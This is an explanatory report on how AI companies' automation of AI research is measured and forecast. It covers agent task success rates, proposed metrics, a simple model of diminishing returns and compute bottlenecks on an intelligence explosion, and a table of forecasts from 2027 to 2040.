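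*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. The agents failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments.

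| Company | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth of a capability index compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast |
| All developers | The same | 1.4 times as fast |
| Google | Speed of AI R&D from end to end | No significant acceleration |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46% |

These results can all be true, since the companies may be at different stages and a task success rate does not measure speed. But the disagreement shows how much the answer depends on the measure, which is why Chan and colleagues proposed reading 14 metrics together. Their first metric, performance on AI R&D tests, includes reproducing papers. They argue that such scores can show that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is.

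Several of their other metrics would replace invented numbers in the calculations above with measured ones. Software that tracked researchers' time could measure the share spent on checking. A count of defects in agents' work, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it, would show how much checking that work needs. Companies could also report how much less computing they need each year to reach a given score, which is a more direct measure of progress than the amount of code.

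Surveys and trials have been harder to use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up, but says that randomised trials of the effect had become unreliable.

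Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes keeping a list of everything AI researchers do, and is named after a database of the tasks in American jobs. It divides research at an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates current AI on each from 0 (adds nothing) to 5 (does the task with little or no human involvement). A forecaster could use such a list to see that a better reproduction score is relevant to writing and running experiments but not to, say, deciding whether to use a new training recipe in a larger model.

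The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a count of automated tasks could mislead. If AI could do 54 of 60 tasks but the other six took 40% of researchers' time, the speed-up would be at most 2.5-fold. AI systems might also skip some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues.

### Why automated research might not cause an intelligence explosion

Some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). That speedup requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Diminishing returns could prevent it, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

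Suppose AI does all the research, and that each doubling in the quality of its software makes it work twice as fast. The first doubling takes 12 months. The time for each later one depends on how much more work it needs than the one before:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × growth in work / 2

| Work needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
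| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into four years. Some other limit would have to end the process. In the last row, progress slows even though AI has automated all the research.

A shortage of computing power could make the results in the first row resemble those in the last. Suppose waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips takes six of the first 12 months. For the second doubling, the thinking and coding take 4.5 months (6 × 1.5 / 2), and the experiments take nine months if they also grow by half. The second doubling then takes 13.5 months instead of nine, and the third takes almost 17.

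Agents also use computing power that could have gone to experiments. Three of the people Owen interviewed in 2024 thought this might hold automation back even after the models were good enough. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents already cost up to $23,000 a day, enough to rent about 480 GPUs around the clock at $2 per GPU-hour.

The main counterargument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the computing power. If every doubling in software quality also halved the computing power needed for a given finding, experiments for the second doubling would take 4.5 months instead of nine, and that doubling would again take nine months in total. AI companies can also buy more chips, but not as fast as software can improve.

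The evidence from Anthropic somewhat supports forecasts that the acceleration will continue. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether it covered diminishing returns and computing limits over a longer period.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts range from the end of 2027 to 2040, partly because they are about different events.

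| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI R&D at Anthropic plausibly close to fully automated | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, early 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work | Median of mid-2028 |
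| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI R&D automated | About 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo's forecast date for a software engineering milestone had moved forward by more than a year in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because the milestone concerns only software engineering, AI could reach it on time and still be poor at choosing research questions. Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data on the share of the company's research done by AI. If the last tasks are the hardest to automate, that trend will flatten before it reaches 100%.

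Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research, which has no equivalent of a proof checker.

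Erdil, a researcher who has written about computing bottlenecks, gave a median forecast of 2040 in a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel disagrees with him about how likely such an early explosion is, but doesn't treat it as impossible either.
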